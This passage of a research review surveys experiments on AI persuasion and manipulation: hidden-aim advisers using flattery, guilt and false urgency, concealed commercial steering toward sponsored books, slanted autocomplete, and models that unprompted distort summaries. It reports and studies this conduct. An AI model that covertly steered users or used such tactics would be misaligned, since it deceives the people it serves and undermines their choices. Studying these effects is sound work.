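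The associations for single techniques are less reliable than the comparison between the two versions of the model, which rests on random assignment. The model may have used fear mainly when a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective. Another language model counted the techniques, and it was right 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a set of difficult ones. Errors of that size could hide a real association.

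### Benchmarks and what they miss

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, developers more often test the model alone. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen's talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes several methods. The simplest checks whether a model refuses a request to influence someone. More demanding methods use simulated users, experts who try to provoke bad behaviour, records of real chats, or randomised trials with people.

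*DarkBench*, a well-known benchmark, tests models for manipulative design patterns such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026) reports that *DarkBench* put 660 prompts to 14 models and found at least one such pattern in 48 per cent of the replies. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) offers 401 examples in seven categories of harm, each pairing a safe reply with an unsafe one. Benchmarks like these are easy to repeat for every new model and can reveal process harm, but they do not measure whether a reply would change anyone's mind. Gausen points out that this depends on who the user is, what they already thought and how long they have been talking to the system.

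Simulated users can only partly replace real participants. When Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model play the participant, the share of replies with manipulative techniques rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent in the version told to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent in the version not told to. They think the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real ones. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how often the model manipulates people, and would not have learned whether the manipulation works.

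### PUPPET and the prediction of belief shift

Shen and colleagues built PUPPET, a classification of manipulation with an accompanying set of conversations, to connect such tests to real changes in belief. Their 1,035 British and American participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Participants were randomly assigned to one of six conditions. In four of these, the assistant had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as making the user more dependent on it) or prosocial (such as encouraging healthy ways of coping), and either had the participant's profile or gave generic advice. In the other two, the assistant was neutral, again with or without a profile.

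Assistants with harmful aims shifted beliefs significantly more than those with prosocial aims. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the assistant was promoting it. Personalisation made no significant difference under either kind of aim (*d* below 0.12 for both), but each comparison included only about 340 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a true effect of 0.2. Average beliefs barely changed after conversations with the neutral assistant that had a profile (−0.5 points). They rose by 3.45 points after conversations with the generic neutral assistant, but this rise was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

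The researchers also tested whether software could estimate from a transcript how far a person's beliefs had shifted. They tried the instructions from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or persuasion, and none tracked belief shift well. The detectors had to match the size of each shift regardless of direction. These shifts averaged 15.7 points, but the average net movement was only 3.3, so much of what the detectors failed to predict was people moving in opposite directions, perhaps often for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The poor match also doesn't necessarily mean that the detectors misjudged the replies, because a user can ignore a manipulative reply.

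Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. GPT-4o reached 0.46, so its predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Some of this correlation may have come from the models seeing each person's first rating, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for predicting that nobody would change their mind. These models are far too inaccurate to identify which users an assistant has influenced, though they might help to compare large sets of conversations.

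### Separating good influence from bad

Researchers cannot tell from a belief shift alone whether the person was better informed or merely steered. Hewitt and colleagues propose judging the influence of AI models against *deliberative polls*. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them argue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who accept this as a fair way to change minds can check whether an AI model moves opinion in the same direction as the poll did, without having to agree on which policy is right.

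Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four earlier American polls and had 4,088 people each talk to one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. Across the proposals, opinions in the first group tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, but those in the travel group did not. Deliberation in the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, which the conversations with AI did not do. The researchers suggest sycophancy may be the reason, since a model may agree with users where a fellow citizen would argue, but they did not test this.

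Researchers can use the method to check for bias without first settling political disputes. A model that consistently moved opinion against the polls would deserve investigation, particularly if its developer stood to gain. Agreement with a poll is less informative, because a model could bring people to the same conclusion through flattery or invented facts, and the harm that Susser and colleagues see in hidden influence would remain. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and advise against training models to match the polls. Their standard also requires recent polls on the same questions, which don't exist for most personal advice, such as which mattress to buy.

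### Whether the effects carry over to ordinary life

Participants in these experiments are mostly paid volunteers who talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot about a subject somebody else has chosen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a median conversation length of 14 minutes and acknowledges that this would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. There is some evidence to the contrary, since participants who discussed policy in Hewitt and colleagues' study sent an average of 6.6 messages when only two were required, and 72 per cent of them enjoyed the conversation.

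Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) checked for this by asking participants what they thought the study was about. Most said it was about opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants. Participants who had not guessed the purpose were probably not adjusting their answers to suit it. This defence is weaker in experiments where the chatbot openly argues a case and participants rate their views again straight afterwards, because the purpose is easier to guess.

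Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most direct test so far, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a full assistant with web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. People who already used AI could bring over their preferences from their usual assistant. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks, and some then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

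Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just touched zero. One open conversation moved it about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, hidden persuasion would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21 in 100, though some of those 21 may reflect a demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want.

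Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But users who encountered it moved by only an estimated 0.068. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded, and the weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up. Passing mentions seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

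Users of the slanted assistant rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary assistant rated theirs, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The difference in ratings can't be explained by people suspecting bias or persuasion where there is none, because the comparison group rated an unslanted assistant. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting a larger effect would need its assistant to argue more often or more forcefully, and would therefore risk losing customers.

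This is good evidence against the fear that a single hidden instruction could quietly change millions of votes. It is less reassuring about advice, because the assistant in the experiment had to steer conversations towards a subject that users had seldom raised. Someone who asks why they sleep badly has already raised a subject that a mattress retailer could use to promote its products. In an additional test closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that was secretly either favourable or balanced. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and by 0.101 three weeks later. That is less than half the effect of the open argument about basic income, but about five times that of the hidden one. It is still unknown how large the effect would be for unpaid users who asked the question for their own reasons.

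## Defaults in suggested text and preset choices

In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden instruction had little effect, partly because the subject seldom came up. By contrast, a writing assistant that completes sentences makes suggestions while someone is already writing about the subject, often before they have decided what to say. Suppose the poor sleeper is posting on a health forum and pauses after typing "I keep waking at three because". The assistant suggests "my mattress no longer supports my back" in grey text after the cursor, and they can accept it by pressing one key.

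Such a suggestion resembles a *default*, the option or text that stays in place if the user changes nothing. Psychologists have studied defaults mostly in areas such as pensions, insurance and shopping, and their results help explain why a ready-made sentence is hard to ignore.

### Why people keep what is already there

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, comparing those who had to opt in to something with those who had to opt out of it. Making an option the default increased its uptake by an average *d* of 0.68, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. But the results varied widely. The default clearly increased uptake in 46 cases, had no clear effect in ten and reduced uptake in two, so the average does not reliably predict the effect of any particular default.

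Researchers usually give three reasons why people tend to keep defaults. Keeping the default saves effort, including the effort of working out what one wants. People may also take it as a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, they judge the alternatives against it, so its advantages come to mind first.

In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues compared these explanations by asking 190 adults to imagine that a contractor renovating their home had fitted one kind of light bulb and would swap it for another at no extra cost. When the contractor had fitted efficient but expensive bulbs, 20 per cent of participants switched to the cheap, inefficient kind. When the cheap bulbs were already fitted, 44 per cent kept them. Participants wrote down their thoughts before deciding, and they tended to list more advantages of the installed bulb and to list them earlier.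 These differences in their thoughts statistically accounted for the effect of the default. Participants' ratings of how far they had wanted an easy choice, or had followed the contractor's apparent wishes, did not predict who kept the installed bulb.

In a further experiment, Dinner and colleagues controlled the order in which people listed their reasons and found that this could weaken the default effect. This suggests that thinking of a bulb's advantages first helps produce a preference for it, rather than only resulting from one. Sullivan, Breslav and colleagues, in *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices*, tracked people's eye movements and also found that defaults changed what people attended to and how much they valued it. The defaults did not simply prompt quick, unreflective choices, and they had limited effects when they conflicted with people's goals.

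Defaults probably also influence people because they seem like recommendations and because keeping them takes less effort. Participants may not know why they chose as they did, and keeping the default saved them little effort because the house was imaginary and the swap was free. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects where people were likely to see the default as advice or as the status quo.

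All three explanations apply to the grey text on the health forum, although it disappears if the poor sleeper keeps typing and so is not strictly a default. Accepting the clause is easier than composing one, its fluent wording can make it seem well informed, and reading it makes the sleeper think about the mattress.

### The first large experiment

Earlier studies had indicated that slanted text suggestions could affect reviews of films and restaurants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether such suggestions could also change opinions on a public issue. They had 1,506 Americans reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue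 either that social media is good or that it is bad. Suggestions appeared about a second and a half after a writer paused, and the writer could accept them word by word.

By the paper's estimate, people with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). The experiment had no neutral assistant, but using an assistant could not by itself have moved the two groups in opposite directions.

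Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those whose view the suggestions supported, and 30 per cent of those whose view they contradicted, disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". The question was flawed because someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided could not answer it well. Participants also tended to miss the effect on themselves. Only about a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who did not, said it had inspired or changed their argument.

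### A larger test with warnings

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Science Advances*) extended the method to five issues in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received AI suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who used the writing assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale. They also moved further than the people who had read the list.

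The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded everyone's views weeks in advance, so they could measure how each person's opinion changed instead of only comparing groups at the end. The views of participants with a slanted assistant again moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant went on to argue that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

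About 30 per cent of the participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted. This suggests that reading a suggestion may be enough to shift an opinion. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because participants chose whether to accept suggestions rather than being randomly assigned to do so. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that the shift came only from people who accepted suggestions to finish sooner.

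Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore warned some participants about the slant before they began writing and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. The experiment split 1,097 people into several groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, but Williams-Ceci had expected a clear one because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning may need to appear alongside the slanted suggestion. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a notice helped when an AI model argued openly.

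Slanted suggestions can also affect decisions about other people. The University of Chicago describes an experiment in which participants wrote about job candidates with an assistant's help and then made salary offers. They offered "Jennifer" less than "John" when the suggestions were neutral or stressed her warmth, but the gap largely disappeared when the suggestions described her as analytical and confident. The assistant had this effect just by changing the wording it suggested, without having to persuade participants that Jennifer was competent.

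### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between a suggestion appearing and the text being finished. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them straight afterwards, playing back a recording of the session and pausing it to ask what they had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Three steps recurred in the interviews.

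First, the suggestion captures attention. It appears when writers pause, often while they are thinking about what to write next. One participant recalled, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Reading suggestions also takes time. In the logs, people with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, and suggestions were on their screens for nearly two minutes of an average session of just over four.

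The writer then decides whether to include the suggestion, usually by asking whether they agree with it. Agreeing with a suggestion is easier than working out their own view, which is what they had set out to do. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others admired the prose and took it as a sign of expertise. Two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted sentences without reading them to the end.

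In the last step, the writer makes the text personal. One participant accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society", deleted "overall" because it seemed too strong, and then described experiences of their own to explain why they had said it. The participant was now supporting the assistant's claim with their own evidence. The poor sleeper might do the same with the mattress suggestion, adding that it sags in the middle and that their back felt stiff last week. Both details could be true, and they would make it look as if the sleeper had worked out the explanation alone.

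Participants felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything. One denied being influenced because they had turned down some of the suggestions. But they could choose only among the ideas the assistant offered, and even those who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it in their text, so its suggestions still determined what they wrote about. Feeling like the author is therefore not evidence that a writer was uninfluenced. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends limiting suggestions to about a sentence so that writers keep their own voice, and reports that people who took 28 to 30 per cent of their text from an AI felt less ownership of it but still felt some. However, Williams-Ceci and colleagues used suggestions of about that length, and these still changed opinions.

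The logs fit this account. Among people with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6 per cent of the suggested topics and 14.5 per cent of the finished text. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. These ratios probably overstate the assistant's effect, because it continued whatever the user had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would receive suggestions about addiction. The difference in topics between the groups given the two slanted assistants is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them.

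*Reactive Writers* explains an effect that its data had already shown, so it does not count as a second demonstration. Bhat, Jakesch and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech also co-wrote all three papers, so replications by unconnected researchers would make the finding more secure.

### Why the writer's opinion changes

An assistant could change what people write without changing what they believe. Jakesch and colleagues considered three reasons why beliefs moved as well.

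The simplest explanation for the shift in writers' views is that the suggestions contained convincing arguments they had not thought of. Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed described this, including one who said the suggestions had persuaded them that social media has more drawbacks than benefits. However, new information does not seem to be the whole explanation, because people who read the same arguments as a list changed their views less. Jakesch and colleagues add that the slant was present from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This is weaker evidence, since a good argument in the first suggestion could persuade someone immediately. The comparison with the list isn't decisive either, because suggestions may convey information more effectively by arriving repeatedly and fitting the sentence in progress.

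The second explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written three sentences against social media may conclude that they dislike it, or may adjust their view to avoid feeling inconsistent. In the 2023 experiment, the influence was stronger among people who accepted more suggestions, as this explanation predicts, but those people may have been more inclined to agree from the start. The explanation also doesn't easily account for participants who accepted no suggestions and shifted anyway. It could still apply to them if they wrote slanted sentences of their own in response to the suggestions, as the log analysis indicates some did.

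Writing about one side may simply make its arguments easier to recall during the survey, a related possibility that Williams-Ceci mentions. This would be the same process that Dinner and colleagues observed with light bulbs. It would also explain why rejecting suggested text offers little protection, since a person has to read a suggestion to reject it.

The third explanation is social pressure. People often treat computers a little like other people, and might go along with an assistant to be agreeable or because it seems to know more. Participants in 2023 credited the assistant with expertise, and when it contradicted them, only 15 per cent said it lacked knowledge. But their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to comply, and the people interviewed later also said they felt free to refuse. Self-reports are weak evidence about subtle pressure, but social pressure still has the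 least support of the three explanations.

None of the experiments can settle the question, and Williams-Ceci says that hers were not designed to. The answer affects the choice of remedy. Adding counterarguments should help if information is the main cause, but if the cause is what people write, it would help more to delay suggestions until they have written down their own view. Naaman turns to AI only after writing down his thoughts.

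### When the assistant writes the whole draft

A complete draft is a default because it stays as it is unless the writer changes it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. For each proposal, the participant rated their agreement, noted their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph based on one of these three inputs, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

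Writers may leave an AI draft unchanged simply because they agree with it. In about half the cases where writers preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it expressed their opinion better. But readers who did not know which paragraphs came from AI judged the writers to be more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points) in the AI versions. When asked separately, most writers said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

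In a follow-up with 669 writers, some were warned in a pop-up message that AI tends to exaggerate writers' positions. They edited the AI's paragraphs no more often than the other writers and liked them no less. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain why writers prefer the AI's paragraphs. However, a writer can believe a general warning without noticing which sentence in a particular draft goes too far. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. Training it to avoid exaggeration did reduce the problem, but made writers less willing to accept its drafts. The study measured how writers appeared to others, so it does not show whether their own opinions moved towards the more extreme versions they had approved.

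### Settings that stay as the company left them

Before users type anything, a company has made some choices for them, such as whether the assistant keeps a memory, whether the company may train models on their chats, and whether those chats may influence the advertisements they see. The company can also change what a preset does. Since ChatGPT began compiling memories in the background in 2025, a user who just keeps chatting leaves a fuller record than in 2024.

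The best evidence on how many people change these presets comes from other fields. *Social Care Insurance*, a review of research on insurance choices, describes a study of American employees by Madrian and Shea. A year after joining the company, 86 per cent of those enrolled automatically were saving for retirement, compared with 49 per cent of those who had to sign up. Both groups were free to choose, so the preset seems to have determined whether about 37 in every 100 employees saved. The average reported by Jachimowicz and colleagues does not cover assistant settings either, because they stopped collecting studies in May 2017, before any of today's assistants existed.

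Defaults are likely to have a strong effect on memory settings because users must find the setting before they can change it, and the drawbacks of leaving it alone are hard to see. *Framing the Default* also notes that people often prefer to keep things as they are, and someone whose assistant has learned their habits over several months would lose something by switching memory off. Defaults may matter less for advertising, because they influence people less when they conflict with what people want, and Monteiro and colleagues found discomfort with advertisers. But this discomfort would protect only users who know that the setting exists.

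For the same reason, a company cannot assume that users approve of memory just because few switch it off. Users who have considered the setting and like it leave it on, but so do users who have never heard of it and don't know what they have allowed the assistant to keep or infer. A company could distinguish the two groups by switching memory off by default for a random half of new users, and later asking both halves what they believe their assistant stores.

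### Agents that fill in what the user left open

Requests to an agent nearly always leave some details unspecified. If the poor sleeper tells an assistant like OpenAI's Dots to order blackout blinds, the assistant still has to choose a shop, a price range, a fabric and a delivery date. These choices become the defaults. If the assistant asks for approval before paying, the sleeper sees a full basket with one button to confirm, and starting again would take far more effort than confirming. They may also assume that the assistant has compared the alternatives. If it favours shops that pay for a place at the top of its list, the sleeper may never learn that there were other shops.

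An agent's choice differs from most defaults that psychologists have tested because the user may not see the alternatives. Dinner and colleagues' participants knew about both light bulbs, and an employee enrolled in a pension can see that not saving is possible. The person confirming the basket may see only one set of blinds, so they have no chance to consider the advantages of the others. But people know roughly what they want to pay for blinds, and they find out whether the blinds keep out the light, which gives them a check that the essay writers did not have.

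No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice or change the choices an agent has filled in for them. The low editing rate for AI drafts suggests that many would leave these choices unchanged, but people may check more carefully when a mistake would cost them money, as with buying the wrong blinds, than when they approve a paragraph for a study. A direct test would have agents fill the same gap with randomly assigned products, count how many users changed the product, and ask users whether they knew the agent had made a choice.

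## Framing in answers, summaries and recommendations

An answer can steer a user through its *framing*, which includes the choice of facts, their order, the emphasis each one gets, and the tone. An agent that fills a basket with one set of blinds doesn't show the user the alternatives, but framing can influence even a user who sees them all. Unlike suggested text, which affects people who are writing something of their own, framing affects anyone who reads a reply.

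### One trial, two true summaries

Suppose the poor sleeper asks an assistant whether a weighted blanket would help, and the only evidence is one (invented) trial. For a month, 100 bad sleepers used a weighted blanket and another 100 did not. Forty people with a blanket slept better, and so did 30 people without one. Twelve of the blanket users gave up because they got too hot. The assistant could summarise this as follows:

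> In a month-long trial, people with a weighted blanket were a third more likely to sleep better. Nearly nine in ten kept using it to the end.

Or it could write:

> In a month-long trial, 60 per cent of people with a weighted blanket slept no better, and about one in eight gave up because of the heat. Most of those who improved would probably have done so anyway.

Both summaries are accurate, but the first would probably persuade more people to buy a blanket. It describes a difference of 10 people in 100 as "a third more likely" and omits the heat. The second starts with the failures. The poor sleeper sees only one summary and can't tell from it how the other would have read. If the assistant gave both counts, 40 in 100 with a blanket and 30 in 100 without, the sleeper could work out either version.

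### Slant that nobody ordered

Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and two colleagues tested whether an accurate answer can shift opinion when nobody has asked for a slant. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes how 1,912 people read short accounts of two events in American history, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests for greater representation of ethnic minorities in academia. Some read the Wikipedia entries, and others read summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. The researchers also had GPT-4o write versions with a liberal or conservative slant, keeping the facts accurate and changing only the framing.

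Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as whether labour strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the neutral GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, according to Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. This difference is very small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full point and the rest not moving. Karell had half expected to find no effect, and thinks one appeared because few people have firm opinions about these events. He doubts that a summary of the September 11 attacks would have had an effect.

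The experiment compared GPT-4o's summaries with Wikipedia, which has its own framing. It therefore shows that replacing one accurate account with another can change readers' opinions, but not which of the two is slanted. The deliberately liberal summaries moved opinions in the same direction as the neutral ones, which fits the researchers' explanation that GPT-4o had picked up a liberal leaning from its training text. The conservative summaries had a statistically significant effect only on readers who called themselves conservative. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and other models may lean differently or not at all.

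Karell suggests that such small effects could accumulate in people who consult a chatbot often. Nobody has shown this yet. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues found no sign of a build-up, although its assistant rarely discussed the subject in question.

### Summaries at the top of a search page

Search engines now show AI summaries even to people who never open a chatbot. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The rest had a summary of either the benefits or the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

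Participants' attitudes moved towards the side the summary presented, by a *d* of 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms. Jakesch and colleagues found effects of about the same size for slanted writing suggestions, though here participants only had to look at a page. Summaries of harms also changed what people said they intended to do (*d* = 0.21) and which policies they supported (*d* = 0.23). Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either, but the difference between the two kinds of summary was too uncertain to show that summaries of harms have more effect.

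Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but did not have a greater effect on intentions or policy support. In several comparisons, people with more trust in AI also appeared to shift more. People who knew less about the issue responded more to summaries of benefits, as one would expect from Karell's reasoning about obscure events, but not to summaries of harms.

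Xu and colleagues chose which side each summary took, so their results show what a one-sided summary can do, but not how often real search engines produce one. Because the control group saw no summary, the effect also includes whatever people learned from the extra text.

### Detail and confidence

An assistant can make the same claim briefly or at length, and hesitantly or confidently. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied both length and confidence in an experiment with 304 Americans. Each participant rated their belief in 12 factual claims and 12 statements of opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses had at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics, while brief ones had one source and one fact. The researchers then produced hesitant ("I'm not sure"), plain and emphatic ("undoubtedly")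 versions of each response without changing its content.

Detailed responses in the plain tone changed beliefs most. Emphatic ones also shifted people along the scale but were less likely to make them change sides. That could be because strong assurances put off people who disagree, though the experiment was not designed to test this. Wu and colleagues noticed that their language model wrote without hedging unless they told it to. The most persuasive tone was therefore close to the model's default, and a user would have little reason to see it as a tone.

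In the factual task the AI was always right, and the share of participants on the correct side rose from 63 to 80 per cent. More sources and statistics are also legitimate reasons to change one's mind, so much of the effect of detail may be rational persuasion. A change in tone, however, leaves the evidence the same. Hedging helps readers when it matches the strength of the evidence, but a model can mislead them by stating a weak finding as plainly as a strong one. "Weighted blankets improve sleep" and "one small trial suggests that weighted blankets may improve sleep" could both describe the invented trial, but only the second helps the user judge how much to rely on the finding.

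Participants moved away from the AI's position in 19 per cent of cases, partly because they had misread which side it was on. When Wu and colleagues instead used the position participants thought the AI had taken, the figure fell to 12 per cent.

### Reviews that change in the summary

Framing in summaries of product reviews may affect what people choose to buy. Abeer Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a language model's summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52 per cent after reading an original review. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 per cent.

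The researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as a negative review that had become positive. The experiment therefore shows how much a badly distorted summary can matter, but not that summaries generally make people more likely to buy. In Alessa, Somane and colleagues' *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most models changed the framing in roughly 15 per cent of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5 per cent. The most common change in Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

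Nobody had told these models to favour anything. They also tended to leave out nuances from later in the text, so a reviewer who began with praise and ended by reporting a broken hinge might come across as satisfied. The researchers tried 18 ways of correcting such distortions and found none that worked for every model and situation.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Distortion can be deliberate when a company has something to sell. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people everyday decisions to discuss with an AI adviser. One group considered purchases such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and the other considered emotional problems such as low self-esteem or a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision came with four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. The worse purchases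 included a product that did not exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. The worse responses to emotional problems were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. Chance decided which of three advisers they got:

- a neutral adviser, which had instructions to serve the user
- an adviser with a hidden aim, to steer the user towards one of the worse options
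- an adviser with the same aim and a set of established influence tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency

The hidden aim was a score that gave the adviser 100 points if the participant chose the target option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best. All the advisers used a profile of the participant's personality, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the aim from any help the profile gave.

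The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives the published results. The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The influence tactics did not reliably increase this shift. Similarly, Google DeepMind's model was about equally successful with and without instructions to manipulate.

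| Adviser | Called it helpful (purchases) | Called it helpful (emotional problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

Such ratings are a weak test of awareness, and participants' unprompted comments are better evidence. In the purchase scenarios, 13 per cent of participants whose adviser had a hidden aim but used no tactics mentioned a possible ulterior motive. The figure was 29 per cent when the adviser also used tactics, and zero with the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, the figures for the two hidden-aim advisers were 8 and 10 per cent, not clearly different from the 2.5 per cent for the neutral adviser.

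These figures probably understate how many people were suspicious, because nobody asked them directly. Each group also had only about 40 people, so 13 and 29 per cent represent about five and eleven people. If the difference is real, the tactics made people more suspicious of the adviser without making it more effective. A company that wanted to steer its customers would then do better with a pleasant adviser that favoured certain options without using these tactics or disclosing the preference.

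The decisions were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing if they favoured a useless fitness tracker. They may have deferred to the adviser more readily than they would have with their own money at stake.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and let each of them choose a real book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles with an average price of $7.40. A fifth of the books that participants saw were "sponsored". The researchers chose these at random, so they were no better or worse than the others on average. About 20 per cent of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance, so any higher share reflects the promotion.

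One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. A second group talked to a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book in neutral language. A third group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A fourth group used the same persuasive chatbot, but with a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. For the fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people and hide that it was doing so. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the differences between models were not significant.

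| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

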